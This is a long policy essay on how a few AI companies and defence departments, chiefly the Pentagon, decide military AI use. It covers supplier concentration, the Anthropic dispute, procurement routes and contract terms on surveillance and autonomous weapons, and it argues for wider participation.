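# Who Decides How AI Is Used in War: Concentration Among a Few Companies and Defence Departments, and the Case for Wider Participation

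## What is decided about military AI, by whom, and for whom?

Military artificial intelligence is the use of AI by armed forces in weapons, operational planning, intelligence analysis, surveillance, cyber operations and logistics. A few technology companies make frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems available, and a defence department that wants one has to agree terms with its supplier. Those terms partly determine how a state will fight. Civilians affected by the fighting take no part in the negotiations, and neither do other states that depend on the same suppliers.

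The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which watches over the laws of war, is particularly worried about three military uses of AI. The first is cyber operations, where AI could increase the scale of attacks and change how badly they hurt civilians. The second is autonomous weapons, which the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* defines as weapons that select and engage targets without further human action once someone has activated them. Such weapons are already in use. *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War* (Gault, 2026) describes AI-powered Russian drones in Ukraine that pick which people to kill. The third is decision-support systems, which sort large amounts of data and recommend a target or a course of action while a person formally decides. One example is Project Maven, which began as a pilot at the US Department of Defense and sifts drone and satellite footage.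 According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, military leaders credit Maven with greatly reducing the time it takes to identify and strike a target.

Suppliers set rules on what customers may do with their AI, known as usage policies. They can write the same limits into a contract, or build them into the product by training the model to refuse certain requests or by running filters that block them. A government that dislikes such limits can insist on an "all lawful uses" clause, which lets it use the model for anything the law allows, even if the supplier's policy forbids it. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, argues that technical controls matter most in practice, because the effect of a contract term depends on the controls a vendor still has once its model runs inside a government system or another company's platform.

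### Three kinds of decision

A company can make a war easier or harder to fight, and so change what a government thinks it can risk. Hammond-Errey (2026), in *Architectures of AI*, traces this through Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, which connected Ukrainian civilians and soldiers from the start of the Russian invasion in 2022, with disruptions at key moments. Ukraine had received the service largely at SpaceX's discretion, and the Pentagon made the arrangement more conventional by signing a contract with the company for Starlink in Ukraine. The case shows that Ukraine depended on a supplier, but Ukraine was already under attack and was not weighing whether to begin a war. Hammond-Errey also notes that few empirical studies examine how governments reach such decisions. She infers from dependence that suppliers can sway them, and gives no case of a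 government that changed its mind about going to war because of a supplier.

The evidence on the choice of targets is more direct. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use them in fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, had meanwhile told the department in a January 2026 memo to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads that wording as covering a model's built-in refusals as well as limits in the contract. Anthropic and Hegseth were each trying to set what officers could get the software to do in every strike it would later support, rather than choosing individual targets. By March 2026, according to press reports that Tillipman cites, Claude was proposing targets for the American campaign in Iran through a version of Maven supplied by the data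 company Palantir.

A different set of companies, those that run social media and search, influences what people see of a war by choosing how to rank content. Hammond-Errey explains that TikTok gives more weight to a user's interests and Facebook more to the user's friends and contacts, so two people following the same war on the two services may see quite different things. A defence department chooses whether to run an information campaign alongside its military operations, and whom to target. It is hard to say how much either choice changes opinion. Hammond-Errey concedes that the platforms' effect is difficult to study from outside. Her most striking figure is that in 2014, 97 percent of Russians did not believe that Russian separatists had shot down the airliner MH17 over Ukraine. This is evidence that state control of the media can shape beliefs about a war, but it doesn't show what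 effect ranking has.

### The law that already applies

None of this happens in a legal void. The UN Charter governs whether a state may use force at all. International humanitarian law, the body of treaties and customs that limits how wars are fought, governs what happens once fighting starts, and it applies to AI as it does to any other means of warfare. It has three basic duties:

- **Distinction.** Attackers must distinguish civilians and civilian objects from combatants and military objectives, and may direct attacks only at the latter.
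- **Proportionality.** They must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause incidental harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precautions.** They must take constant care to spare civilians. That includes doing everything feasible to verify a target, choosing means and methods that reduce incidental harm, and calling off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not a military one.

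The ICRC stresses that people remain legally responsible for meeting these duties, but software can change how they meet them. "Excessive" has no numerical definition, so a commander has to judge it case by case. If a system instead reports an 80 percent likelihood that a man in a video is a fighter, somebody has chosen what likelihood is high enough, and that person may be an engineer or a procurement official who will never see the video. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that the protection of civilians gradually weakens when states accept such outputs in place of legal assessment. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's work on the law of arms and the conduct of fighting, told Gault that some of these systems come from companies very far from the battlefield, which may not have designed them for it and may not realise what changes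 when soldiers use them under stress.

Under the law of war, the companies' staff and property are civilian by default, but a data centre can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to one side's military action and destroying it would give the other side a definite military advantage. The ICRC therefore warns companies that their military work can expose their employees and customers to harm. A hospital that stores its records in such a data centre could be harmed by a military contract it will probably never hear about.

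### The argument and its premises

The worry about all this has a fairly simple structure, though people seldom set it out in full:

1. A few actors decide how military AI is used.
2. They decide bilaterally, one supplier with one defence department.
3. Serious effects fall on people and states outside the deal.
4. Those outsiders have neither a voice before the decision nor a remedy after it.
5. Therefore the arrangement is dangerous, or illegitimate, or both.

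Evidence can count against each of the premises. Whether the deciders are few depends partly on how many suppliers there are and partly on how easily a buyer could switch between them. *Vatican's AI Monopolies Talk Risks Encouraging Bad Tech Policy* (2026), from ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, describes the AI market as competitive and fast-moving, but it covers the market as a whole rather than the much smaller one for classified military work.

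AI companies and defence departments negotiate their contracts bilaterally, and, as Tillipman points out, those contracts bind only the parties that signed them. Constitutional limits, surveillance statutes and humanitarian law apply to a government whatever its contracts provide. The two parties therefore decide how far to restrain the government beyond the law and, where the law is vague, whose reading of it prevails during an operation. That is narrower than deciding all the rules for military AI, but it can still leave them a great deal to decide where the law is old or sparse. Bilateral deals are not bad in themselves. *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement*, from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war centre, argues that governments should use purchasing to turn legal duties into technical requirements before a system exists, while the design can still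 change.

Supporting the claim about effects on outsiders requires showing how a clause or a setting led to a death, a lost service or a false belief, which is easier to suggest than to document. The claim about voice and remedy applies to some people more than others. Americans can vote for the Congress that funds the Pentagon, while a family under bombardment in Iran has no such vote. Allied governments are somewhere in between, because they can complain and officials in Washington sometimes listen.

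Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion follows only if AI differs in some relevant way from other weapons. Enemy civilians have never had a say in which weapons an army buys, and few people call the purchase of artillery illegitimate for that reason. The law of war exists partly because the people it protects have no vote. The best case for treating AI differently is that its supplier stays involved after the sale. *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (Rozenshtein, 2026) remarks that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then tell it which missions to fly. The maker of a frontier model can do something close to that through refusals, updates and control of access. An AI deal can therefore settle what a state may ask for from day to day, as well as what it can do, which is all that an ordinary arms deal settles.

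Calling this concentration of decisions "dangerous" is also different from calling it "illegitimate". Critics who call it dangerous predict that a few deciders will produce worse results than a wider group would, which a good record would refute. The charge of illegitimacy is about authority, so it would stand even if the few decided well. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) says he thinks Anthropic resisted the government more forcefully than any major AI company has resisted any government. He still objects, because he thinks whether to use AI to identify bombing targets should not depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO".

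### Who makes the argument, and on whose behalf

Writers who worry that too few people decide how AI is used in war disagree about who has been left out. Rozenshtein says American voters have. He describes the rules as the product of "bilateral haggling" between a defence secretary and a startup's chief executive, with no democratic input and nothing that would outlast either of them, and he wants Congress to write the rules instead. Tillipman makes a similar argument but starts from the procurement system, which she argues was not designed to settle questions of surveillance or lethal targeting.

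Abiri makes a wider complaint about the long "constitution" Anthropic has published, which sets out the values it wants Claude to have. He credits the company with being open about it, but argues that being open about a rule does not give anyone the authority to make it, and Claude operates in dozens of countries. The constitution does not even cover the military case, since Anthropic says that it wrote the document for its general-access models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it. The 2026 papal encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* makes a religious form of the same objection, saying that a more moral AI "is not enough if that morality is determined by a few" (quoted in ICLRS's *Building Babel or Rebuilding Jerusalem*, 2026).

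Hammond-Errey, writing from Australia, argues that smaller countries lose some of their freedom to decide on war and peace when foreign companies can coerce them, influence them or offer them inducements. Foreign individuals are affected too. Rosen notes in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that neither Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon nor OpenAI's prohibits mass surveillance of people who are not American. In *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?*, Privacy International asks why companies with customers worldwide should find that acceptable, when a consumer privacy policy that protected only Americans would look absurd.

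The Pentagon has also objected to companies having too much power over how AI is used. The Nation (2026) reports that Emil Michael, its undersecretary for research and engineering, said the department would not have "any BigTech company decide Americans' civil liberties". *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) addresses a similar concern by proposing to build military systems so that the state can replace one company's model with another's and keep authority in human hands.

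These versions of the problem do not all have the same remedy. An act of Congress would address Rozenshtein's concern but might do nothing for an Iranian civilian or an Australian minister. Making models easy to replace would give the state more control, but it would also remove one of the few restraints on the state that come from outside it.

### Four things that may be concentrated

Much of the debate speaks of "concentration" as if it were one thing. It is at least four, and they can come apart.

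*Supply* is the ability to make and run the systems. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* (2025) explains why so few states have it. The cost of skilled people, computing and data, together with export controls on advanced chips, prevents smaller countries from building a national model, so they license one from a company. A state with only one supplier can still write the rules itself, as legislatures have long done for monopolies in other industries.

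*Rule-making* is the power to set the terms of use, and one office can hold it even when there are many suppliers. Hegseth's memo ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language within 180 days. If ten vendors competed, they would then all sell on the same terms, and more competition might well make it harder for any one of them to resist.

*Knowledge* of how the systems are used can be limited to a few people, however many companies supply them. OpenAI and the Pentagon have not released the full text of their agreement, and OpenAI did not say what kind of contract it was when announcing it. Even the two parties to a deal may not know everything. Tillipman notes that when a model reaches the military inside another firm's platform, a separate commercial contract between the two firms may govern what soldiers can do with it, and the developer's direct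 deal with the Pentagon may settle only part of the matter. A legislature could open all this to inspection without increasing the number of suppliers, and it could also pass strict rules without having any way to check whether they are followed.

*Jurisdiction* concerns whose laws and courts can reach the supplier. After the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, Microsoft blocked his official email account in May 2025, according to press reports that Hammond-Errey cites. Having more American providers to choose from would not have helped Khan much, since the same sanctions bind them all. Allies face a milder form of the problem. When the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026, Rosen pointed out that NATO members which had built Claude into shared platforms might have to ask whether they could keep using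 it, who would pay to remove it, and how soon Washington might require its removal.

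## How few companies and governments hold these decisions?

A military AI system depends on several layers of suppliers. Some companies make the chips, while others rent out the computers, train the models, or build the software that an officer uses. The number of companies able to do the work varies by layer, so a single count would be misleading.

### The suppliers, layer by layer

Chips are the most concentrated layer. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of those chips, and the American company Nvidia designs a large share of the ones used to train and run AI models. Google and Amazon design some of their own but also rely on TSMC to make them. ASML, TSMC and Nvidia have little say over how an army uses a model. The most important decision at this layer is which countries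 may buy the chips, and the US government largely makes it through export controls.

Cloud computing is only a little less concentrated. Hammond-Errey cites a 2023 estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 70 percent of the global market, which includes the processors that AI researchers rent. In December 2022 the Pentagon awarded its main cloud contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, to those three and Oracle. The four companies compete for orders under the contract, which caps total spending at $9 billion.

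For frontier models, the Pentagon began with four companies. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, reported that Google, Elon Musk's xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Together the contracts are worth at most $800 million, less than a tenth of the cloud ceiling. The Pentagon did not say which missions the work would support. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, drew on records about the military's dealings with the same four companies. The news site The Intercept had to sue to obtain those records.

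The military had four contractors, but it did not have four models to choose from on its secret networks. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Emil Michael, the undersecretary, said in September 2026 that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", Claude, and called this a mistake. His worry was partly commercial, because the lead in AI changes hands every month or so and a military with one supplier is stuck if that supplier falls behind.

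On May 1, 2026, the War Department allowed more companies to deploy their AI on its classified networks. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the morning's press release listed seven, and the department added Oracle later that day. The department said it wanted to prevent "AI vendor lock", where a customer cannot leave a supplier without great cost.

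Only two of the eight companies on the list are newcomers, Nvidia and Reflection, and Breaking Defense describes Reflection as a startup backed by Nvidia. Four of the others already shared the cloud contract. The Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, had each won one of the 2025 awards. The eight also sell different things. Amazon Web Services and Oracle are on the list chiefly because they run data centres, so they do not give an officer two more frontier models to pick from.

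Palantir is not one of the eight, but soldiers may depend on it more than on any of them. Many targeting staff use the models through its Maven Smart System. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, point out that the government paid to develop this platform, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the US military and its allies. A department may find it very hard to replace the platform, even if it can change the models in it every month.

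GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified general AI portal, had more than 1.3 million users in its first five months, by the War Department's count. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that the department added xAI's and OpenAI's models alongside Google's at the end of August. So three companies now serve the largest group of military users, most of whom probably use the portal for office work.

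### How far the Pentagon has replaced Claude

In early March 2026, just after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic over limits on how its AI could be used, Claude looked almost irreplaceable. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, reported on when defence leaders realised how indispensable the company had become and what losing access would mean.

Six months later Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of classified work had moved to other models. He said that everything running on Maven or other Palantir software had moved months earlier, and that the rest would follow by the end of September. On October 11 Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on American television that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude, with no operational impact. According to Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, Sankar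 listed models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as the replacements, together with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. (A developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained model itself, so that anyone can run it on their own computers.)

Both men have an interest in this account. Michael is defending a decision of his own department, and Sankar told the same interviewer that customers' ability to switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth. Toh and Mullins are more doubtful. They wrote in late October that it remains unclear whether the military has found an adequate replacement for Claude, which it is still struggling to remove from critical systems. But the two reports they link to for that struggle date from March, so they do not contradict what Michael said in September.

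Claude had probably left most classified systems by the autumn. It is harder to judge whether the replacements are as good. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than either. But an unnamed official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home could produce what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features in GenAI.mil, which could not yet build agents or work inside an inbox, and did not claim that the models were worse.

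Even by the Pentagon's own account, replacing a supplier took more than half a year. The Pentagon could choose among several American companies with models of similar quality, and much of the work ran on a platform that already let users change models. Few other defence ministries could count on both advantages.

### China, Israel, Ukraine and Europe

No other country publishes a list that would allow a proper comparison, though partial evidence exists for several.

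China appears to have many suppliers of military AI and one very powerful buyer. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined nearly 3,000 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. Well over a thousand organisations had won at least one, and many were private firms and universities rather than the large state-owned arms makers. The count includes only contracts the military chose to publish, and it treats large and small ones alike. Still, it suggests that a country can buy from many suppliers without sharing authority with them, since none of these suppliers can tell the Chinese military what it may do.

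Israel develops many of its own military AI tools but rents much of the computing from American companies. In 2021 its government signed Project Nimbus, a cloud contract worth about $1.2 billion, with Google and Amazon. Its defence ministry has also been a large Microsoft customer.

Ukraine depends on more companies than any of the others, mostly because so many offered to help. Hammond-Errey cites research finding that at least 18 American technology companies supported Ukraine's war effort, often for free. They provided communications and reconnaissance, supplied information to help choose targets, and defended infrastructure against cyberattacks. Microsoft, Amazon and Google also helped keep the country online and moved critical government data to the cloud, out of reach of Russian missiles.

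NATO has bought Palantir's Maven Smart System, which puts an American company's platform inside the alliance's command structure. France has made Europe's most visible attempt at an alternative, with an agreement that gives its armed forces access to models from the French company Mistral. Australia, which Hammond-Errey writes about most closely, has chosen an American company. In 2024 it announced an AU$2 billion partnership under which a local subsidiary of Amazon Web Services will run the cloud for its most secret military and intelligence data.

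### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities have a standard way to turn such lists into a number. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of all suppliers' market shares, in per cent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of very many tiny firms scores close to zero. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, which is why the index can differ so much from a simple count. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same result. Three invented markets show the effect:

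| Market | Calculation | Index | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four equal suppliers | 4 × 25² | 2,500 | 4 |
| Eight equal suppliers | 8 × 12.5² | 1,250 | 8 |
| Eight suppliers, one with 60% and seven sharing 40% equally | 60² + 7 × 5.71² | about 3,830 | about 2.6 |

Going from four suppliers to eight can therefore halve concentration or raise it considerably. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market with a concentration score above 1,800 as highly concentrated, and only the market of eight equal suppliers falls below that.

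The Pentagon does not publish how much it uses each model, so outsiders cannot calculate the index for its classified AI work, but they can work out some limits. If Michael is right that the military relied on a single model, the score was 10,000. Sankar named four companies whose models the Pentagon uses now. If those four were the only suppliers and had equal shares, the score would be 2,500, and any less even split would raise it. Concentration has therefore probably fallen a great deal but is probably still high. In the global cloud market, if three companies hold 70 percent, they alone contribute at least 1,630 points.

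High scores are not unusual in defence. A Pentagon review in 2022 found that the number of prime contractors in aerospace and defence had fallen from 51 to five since the 1990s. Toh and Mullins see AI as the latest stage of the same history. In their account, the government gave up much of its own capacity to develop technology and expected competition to keep costs down, but the industry then merged into a handful of firms. If so, having few suppliers does not distinguish AI from fighter jets.

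The index also leaves out buyers. Classified American military work has essentially one customer, the Pentagon, and a dominant buyer can dictate terms to any number of sellers. The Pentagon's move from one model to several may therefore have reduced the companies' control over military AI and concentrated it in the department.

The buyer's power depends on how much the sellers want the work. An award of $200 million is less than a tenth of one percent of the $350 billion that Google's parent company took in during 2024, so Google could easily afford to lose it. For a startup, the same sum could be decisive. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) explains that the contracts are also worth more than their price, because they can lead to business with other parts of government and reassure commercial customers. A government can also hurt a company in ways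 an ordinary customer can't, such as by designating it a supply-chain risk, which can cost the company far more than the contract it refused to sign.

### Can a dependent state do without its supplier?

The Pentagon could turn to other American companies, but a smaller state may have fewer options, which is why Hammond-Errey worries about companies using coercion, influence and incentives. A company could coerce a state by withdrawing a service or threatening to. It could exert influence through its place in policy-making or its effect on public opinion, and it might offer help in developing a capability as an incentive.

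She does not separate these sharply, and she counts any removal of a service that a state relies on as coercion or influence. That is probably too broad. A company that cuts off a customer without demanding anything in return has harmed the customer, perhaps badly, but hasn't coerced it. It also matters whether the company made the decision itself or carried out its government's. Three well-documented cases differ considerably on these points.

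At first, SpaceX decided how Starlink could be used in the war in Ukraine. Western governments paid for many of the terminals, and SpaceX initially covered much of the cost of the connection. This early help was closest to an incentive, because it made it easier for Ukraine to keep fighting. In 2022, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, refused an emergency request to extend coverage to Sevastopol in occupied Crimea, where Ukraine planned to attack Russian warships with sea drones. He later wrote that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. His refusal meant that one private citizen prevented, or at least hindered, a military operation by a state defending itself. It is better described as a veto than as coercion, because he attached no demand to it.

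The Pentagon's later contract with SpaceX gave the US government a larger role, which brought its own risk. Reuters reported in February 2025 that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Ukraine's access to Starlink while pressing it to sign a minerals deal. Musk called the report false. If the report was accurate, Washington was using the threat of losing a company's service to coerce Ukraine.

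Ukraine had been getting commercial satellite images from the American company Maxar through a programme that the US government runs and pays for. In March 2025, Maxar confirmed that the government had temporarily suspended Ukrainian accounts in the programme. The suspension came during a wider pause in American military aid and intelligence sharing, when the Trump administration wanted Ukraine to enter negotiations. The United States lifted the pause within days, after Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

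Of the three cases, this is the strongest example of coercion, because there was pressure, a fairly clear aim and a change of position. But the imagery was only one part of the pressure, and Ukraine might have accepted the proposal anyway. The case is weak evidence for Hammond-Errey's claim about companies, because Maxar did not choose the policy, though it does support her broader point that a state fighting with someone else's technology is less free to decide when to stop.

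In September 2025, Microsoft decided to disable some of the cloud storage and AI services used by an Israeli military intelligence unit, on the grounds that its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. It had opened a review after the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call reported in August that the unit was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft kept its other work for the Israeli military.

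The effect was probably modest. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data off Microsoft's servers soon after the first article appeared and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Israel went on with the war. So a company can enforce its own limits on a state, but the state can get round them if a competitor will take the work. Individuals have much less bargaining power than a defence ministry and may have less choice. In 2024 the BBC reported that Microsoft had shut down the email and Skype accounts of Palestinians abroad who were trying to reach their families in Gaza, an example Hammond-Errey also cites. Losing an old email account can mean losing the contacts and records attached to it.

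The imagery and Microsoft cases, like Starlink, concern how a state fought, what it could see, or when it might stop, and the evidence for supplier power is strongest for these decisions. As a more worrying future case, Hammond-Errey cites CSET's argument that American technology companies do so much business in China that it could complicate their decisions if China attacked Taiwan. Taiwan's government would have to guess which services would still be running a week later when deciding whether to resist, so a supplier could affect that decision without saying anything.

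### Ways out of dependence

Several developments might weaken the concentration, and they work at different layers.

New entrants have received more attention. Stone reports that after Anthropic's removal, generals and investors began calling small defence companies such as EdgeRunner AI and Smack Technologies, which had 19 employees. In April 2026, these companies mostly described a surge of meetings and overtures about possible contracts, rather than actual contracts. A firm of Smack's size is also unlikely to train a frontier model from scratch. It will more probably adapt an existing model for military use, which adds competition in applications but doesn't increase the number of frontier developers.

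*Open-weight models* are a more serious challenge to the idea that suppliers are in control. A military that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever the developer later decides. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built a tool on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, even though Meta's licence prohibited military use. Meta could object but could not switch the model off. This protects a dependent state if a supplier withdraws access, though the state still needs chips and engineers to run the model, and a newer model when its copy falls behind. It also means that developers have no way to enforce the usage policies that some people hope will protect civilians.

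Militaries can do a lot with cheap drones and no frontier model. Ukrainian manufacturers train small AI models on footage from the front and run them on inexpensive processors aboard the drone, where they can keep it on target after jamming cuts the pilot's radio link. No American AI company can block this use. But Ukraine's drone makers have relied heavily on Chinese components, and China has restricted exports of some of them, so at least part of the dependence has moved from software to parts such as motors and batteries.

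National AI programmes face the problem of scale. Hammond-Errey's figures are old, but they show a large gap. In November 2022 Australia had 0.88 percent of the computing capacity on the main international list of supercomputers and Britain had 1.3 percent, while the top five countries had 79.1 percent. The list leaves out much of the private capacity that now trains frontier models, so it may well understate the United States' lead. A country can run a decent model for its own forces without matching that capacity, but most would still have to buy the chips from abroad. A national model would therefore give their governments control over refusals and updates but leave them subject to export controls.

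The remaining option is to use commercial models but make each one easy to replace. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* sets out a design in which the supplier's model receives a request and returns an analysis in a standard format. State-owned software assigns each task to a model, checks the output against the state's rules, sends doubtful cases to a human reviewer and records what happened. No action can follow from a model's output until an authorised person approves it. If a supplier changes its policy or withdraws, the state sends the task to another model or uses a simpler method. The paper suggests testing any system a military might buy by asking whether the mission could continue if one supplier pulled out.

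The design is conceptual and untested. The Pentagon's removal of Claude is the closest thing to a trial, and the result was fairly encouraging for replaceable models. But one important difference is that in the paper the state owns the layer that connects the models to the decisions, while in Maven, Palantir owns the platform. Sankar says users choose which models to run on it, which reduces their dependence on OpenAI or Google and makes Palantir itself harder to remove. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop and oversee this part of the system, starting with the data, though they accept that this would be expensive and less efficient at first.

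Replaceable models help allies against a decision by one company, such as Microsoft's in 2025. They don't help against a decision by Washington that binds every American supplier, as the sanctions on Khan did. Ukraine could not have solved the imagery problem by switching to another supplier under the same programme, because Washington controlled the accounts. To be safe from that kind of interruption, a state would need a supplier in another jurisdiction or a system it could run alone, and there are few of either at the frontier.

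## What do the contracts settle?

A defence department must agree with any supplier it picks on what soldiers may do with the model. Political leaders set a policy, purchasing officials turn it into standard contract wording, and the supplier signs or negotiates. Engineers then configure the model to answer some requests and refuse others. An officer using the software sees only how the engineers have configured it to respond.

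One American policy has recently gone through most of these stages. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's contracting-policy office sent out three templates on October 20, 2026. The first is a form for choosing what a vendor must disclose, and the others supply wording for tenders and final contracts. Offices can adapt the wording, but complying with the order is mandatory. The order became standard contract language in about fifteen months, without a vote in Congress.

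### Three ways to buy a model

Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, explains the main purchasing routes in *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, published in Washington Technology. She stresses that contractors routinely restrict how the government uses their products. How far they can do so depends on the purchasing route and on what they negotiate.

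The government most often buys a model as ordinary commercial software. It starts from the vendor's standard terms, including the usage policy, and has to ask for any wider rights and often pay more for them. Much the same happens when an office gets AI as an upgrade to software it already licenses, because changing the AI terms would mean reopening the whole deal. This gives the supplier a strong position on paper, but much less leverage when the buyer has already decided to refuse standard terms, as Hegseth did for the whole Pentagon in January 2026.

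The July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were instead "other transactions", a type of negotiated agreement, used mostly for research and prototypes, that falls outside the main federal purchasing rules. These agreements have no default terms, so the company and the department must negotiate whether to include the company's restrictions. They reduce bureaucracy, but one expert told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that they are also perfect for sweetheart deals. They also settle less in advance about disputes. A supplier under an ordinary federal contract usually has to keep working during a dispute and claim money afterwards, whereas under an other transaction it has only the remedies it negotiated.

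A model can also reach soldiers through an integrator, a company that builds it into a larger product and resells the result. Claude reached the Pentagon both through Anthropic's own prototype agreement and through Palantir, which supplied it on classified networks as part of Maven. Resale probably leaves the developer in the weakest position, because another company stands between it and the soldiers.

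### What The Intercept's lawsuit revealed

Most of what outsiders know about the wording of the 2025 agreements comes from a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit by The Intercept. The government released more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, on the four deals and their later amendments. According to Biddle, the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The work ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting", and the prototypes became the basis of the tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks.

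All four companies also agreed to comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, brief it on how they expected their models to develop, and take part in simulated crises with officials. Google was also to run seminars on responsible AI. In return, the Pentagon could give the companies test data and briefings on its missions, threats and plans.

The companies even agreed to forecast the risks of their own products. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told Biddle that this is a conflict of interest and that independent assessors should do the job. The Pentagon is right to ask developers, because they know things about their models that no outsider knows, but it would be a serious mistake to ask nobody else.

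An amendment to OpenAI's agreement dated February 27, 2026 provides for company engineers to work inside the military. They can go to "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands that run American operations around the world. An engineer working beside officers may notice misuse that a filter would miss. But the engineer is there to help the military use the system, and may be reluctant to interfere.

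Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in armed conflict, told Biddle that the documents cast doubt on the limits these companies say they have set. She noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were declaring "red lines" on autonomous weapons long after signing contracts that mention "autonomous systems". This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since an autonomous system need not be a weapon and could be a drone that carries supplies.

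The most disputed document is a version of OpenAI's agreement, numbered P00003. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that this version calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates". Another document, which both sides signed on February 6, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003 that day. OpenAI says that the released version was an early Pentagon draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the final agreement omits that wording. The Pentagon also says the document was a draft. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing it received is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed contract, then told The Intercept hours later to disregard the confirmation.

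It is unclear whether the clause ever took effect, but OpenAI confirmed in its denial that the Pentagon had asked for it. If OpenAI's account is right, a supplier in early 2026 could still get the Pentagon to drop a term it had asked for.

The government redacted some of the most important parts. It blacked out descriptions of extra products bought under later amendments, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It also blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February 27 amendment. None of the documents released for Google or xAI has such a section, but we can conclude little from this because in September The Intercept was still waiting for the documents on those companies' classified work.

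### OpenAI, Google and xAI compared

OpenAI has disclosed more than the others. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes extracts that let the Pentagon use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes". The Pentagon may not use it to independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy ...". The clause therefore adds no requirement for human control beyond those already in law, regulation or policy. The Pentagon directive it cites, from January 2023, calls for appropriate human judgment and rigorous testing but does not prohibit autonomous weapons.

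OpenAI relies more on technical limits. Its model runs only in the cloud, and the company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on the device itself. OpenAI also says it has "full discretion" over its safety stack (the filters and monitoring software around the model) and can check for itself that the Pentagon respects its limits. Cloud-only deployment would make it hard to put the model inside a drone, but a decision-support system can run in the cloud, and nothing in the published extracts forbids using the model in one.

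OpenAI strengthened its terms on surveillance within days. The original wording ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On March 2 the company announced an added clause barring the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance, including by buying personal data. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) notes that the Defense Intelligence Agency has bought smartphone location data, so the clause addresses an existing military practice. OpenAI says military intelligence agencies would also need a new agreement before using its services.

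Tillipman is wary of the word "intentionally". If an analyst's broader search incidentally produced information about particular Americans, the parties could disagree about whether this broke the rule. She also doubts OpenAI's claim that the contract holds the Pentagon to today's laws and policies even if they later change. The extract gives a date for the weapons directive, which slightly supports the claim, but the wording that would settle the question is not public.

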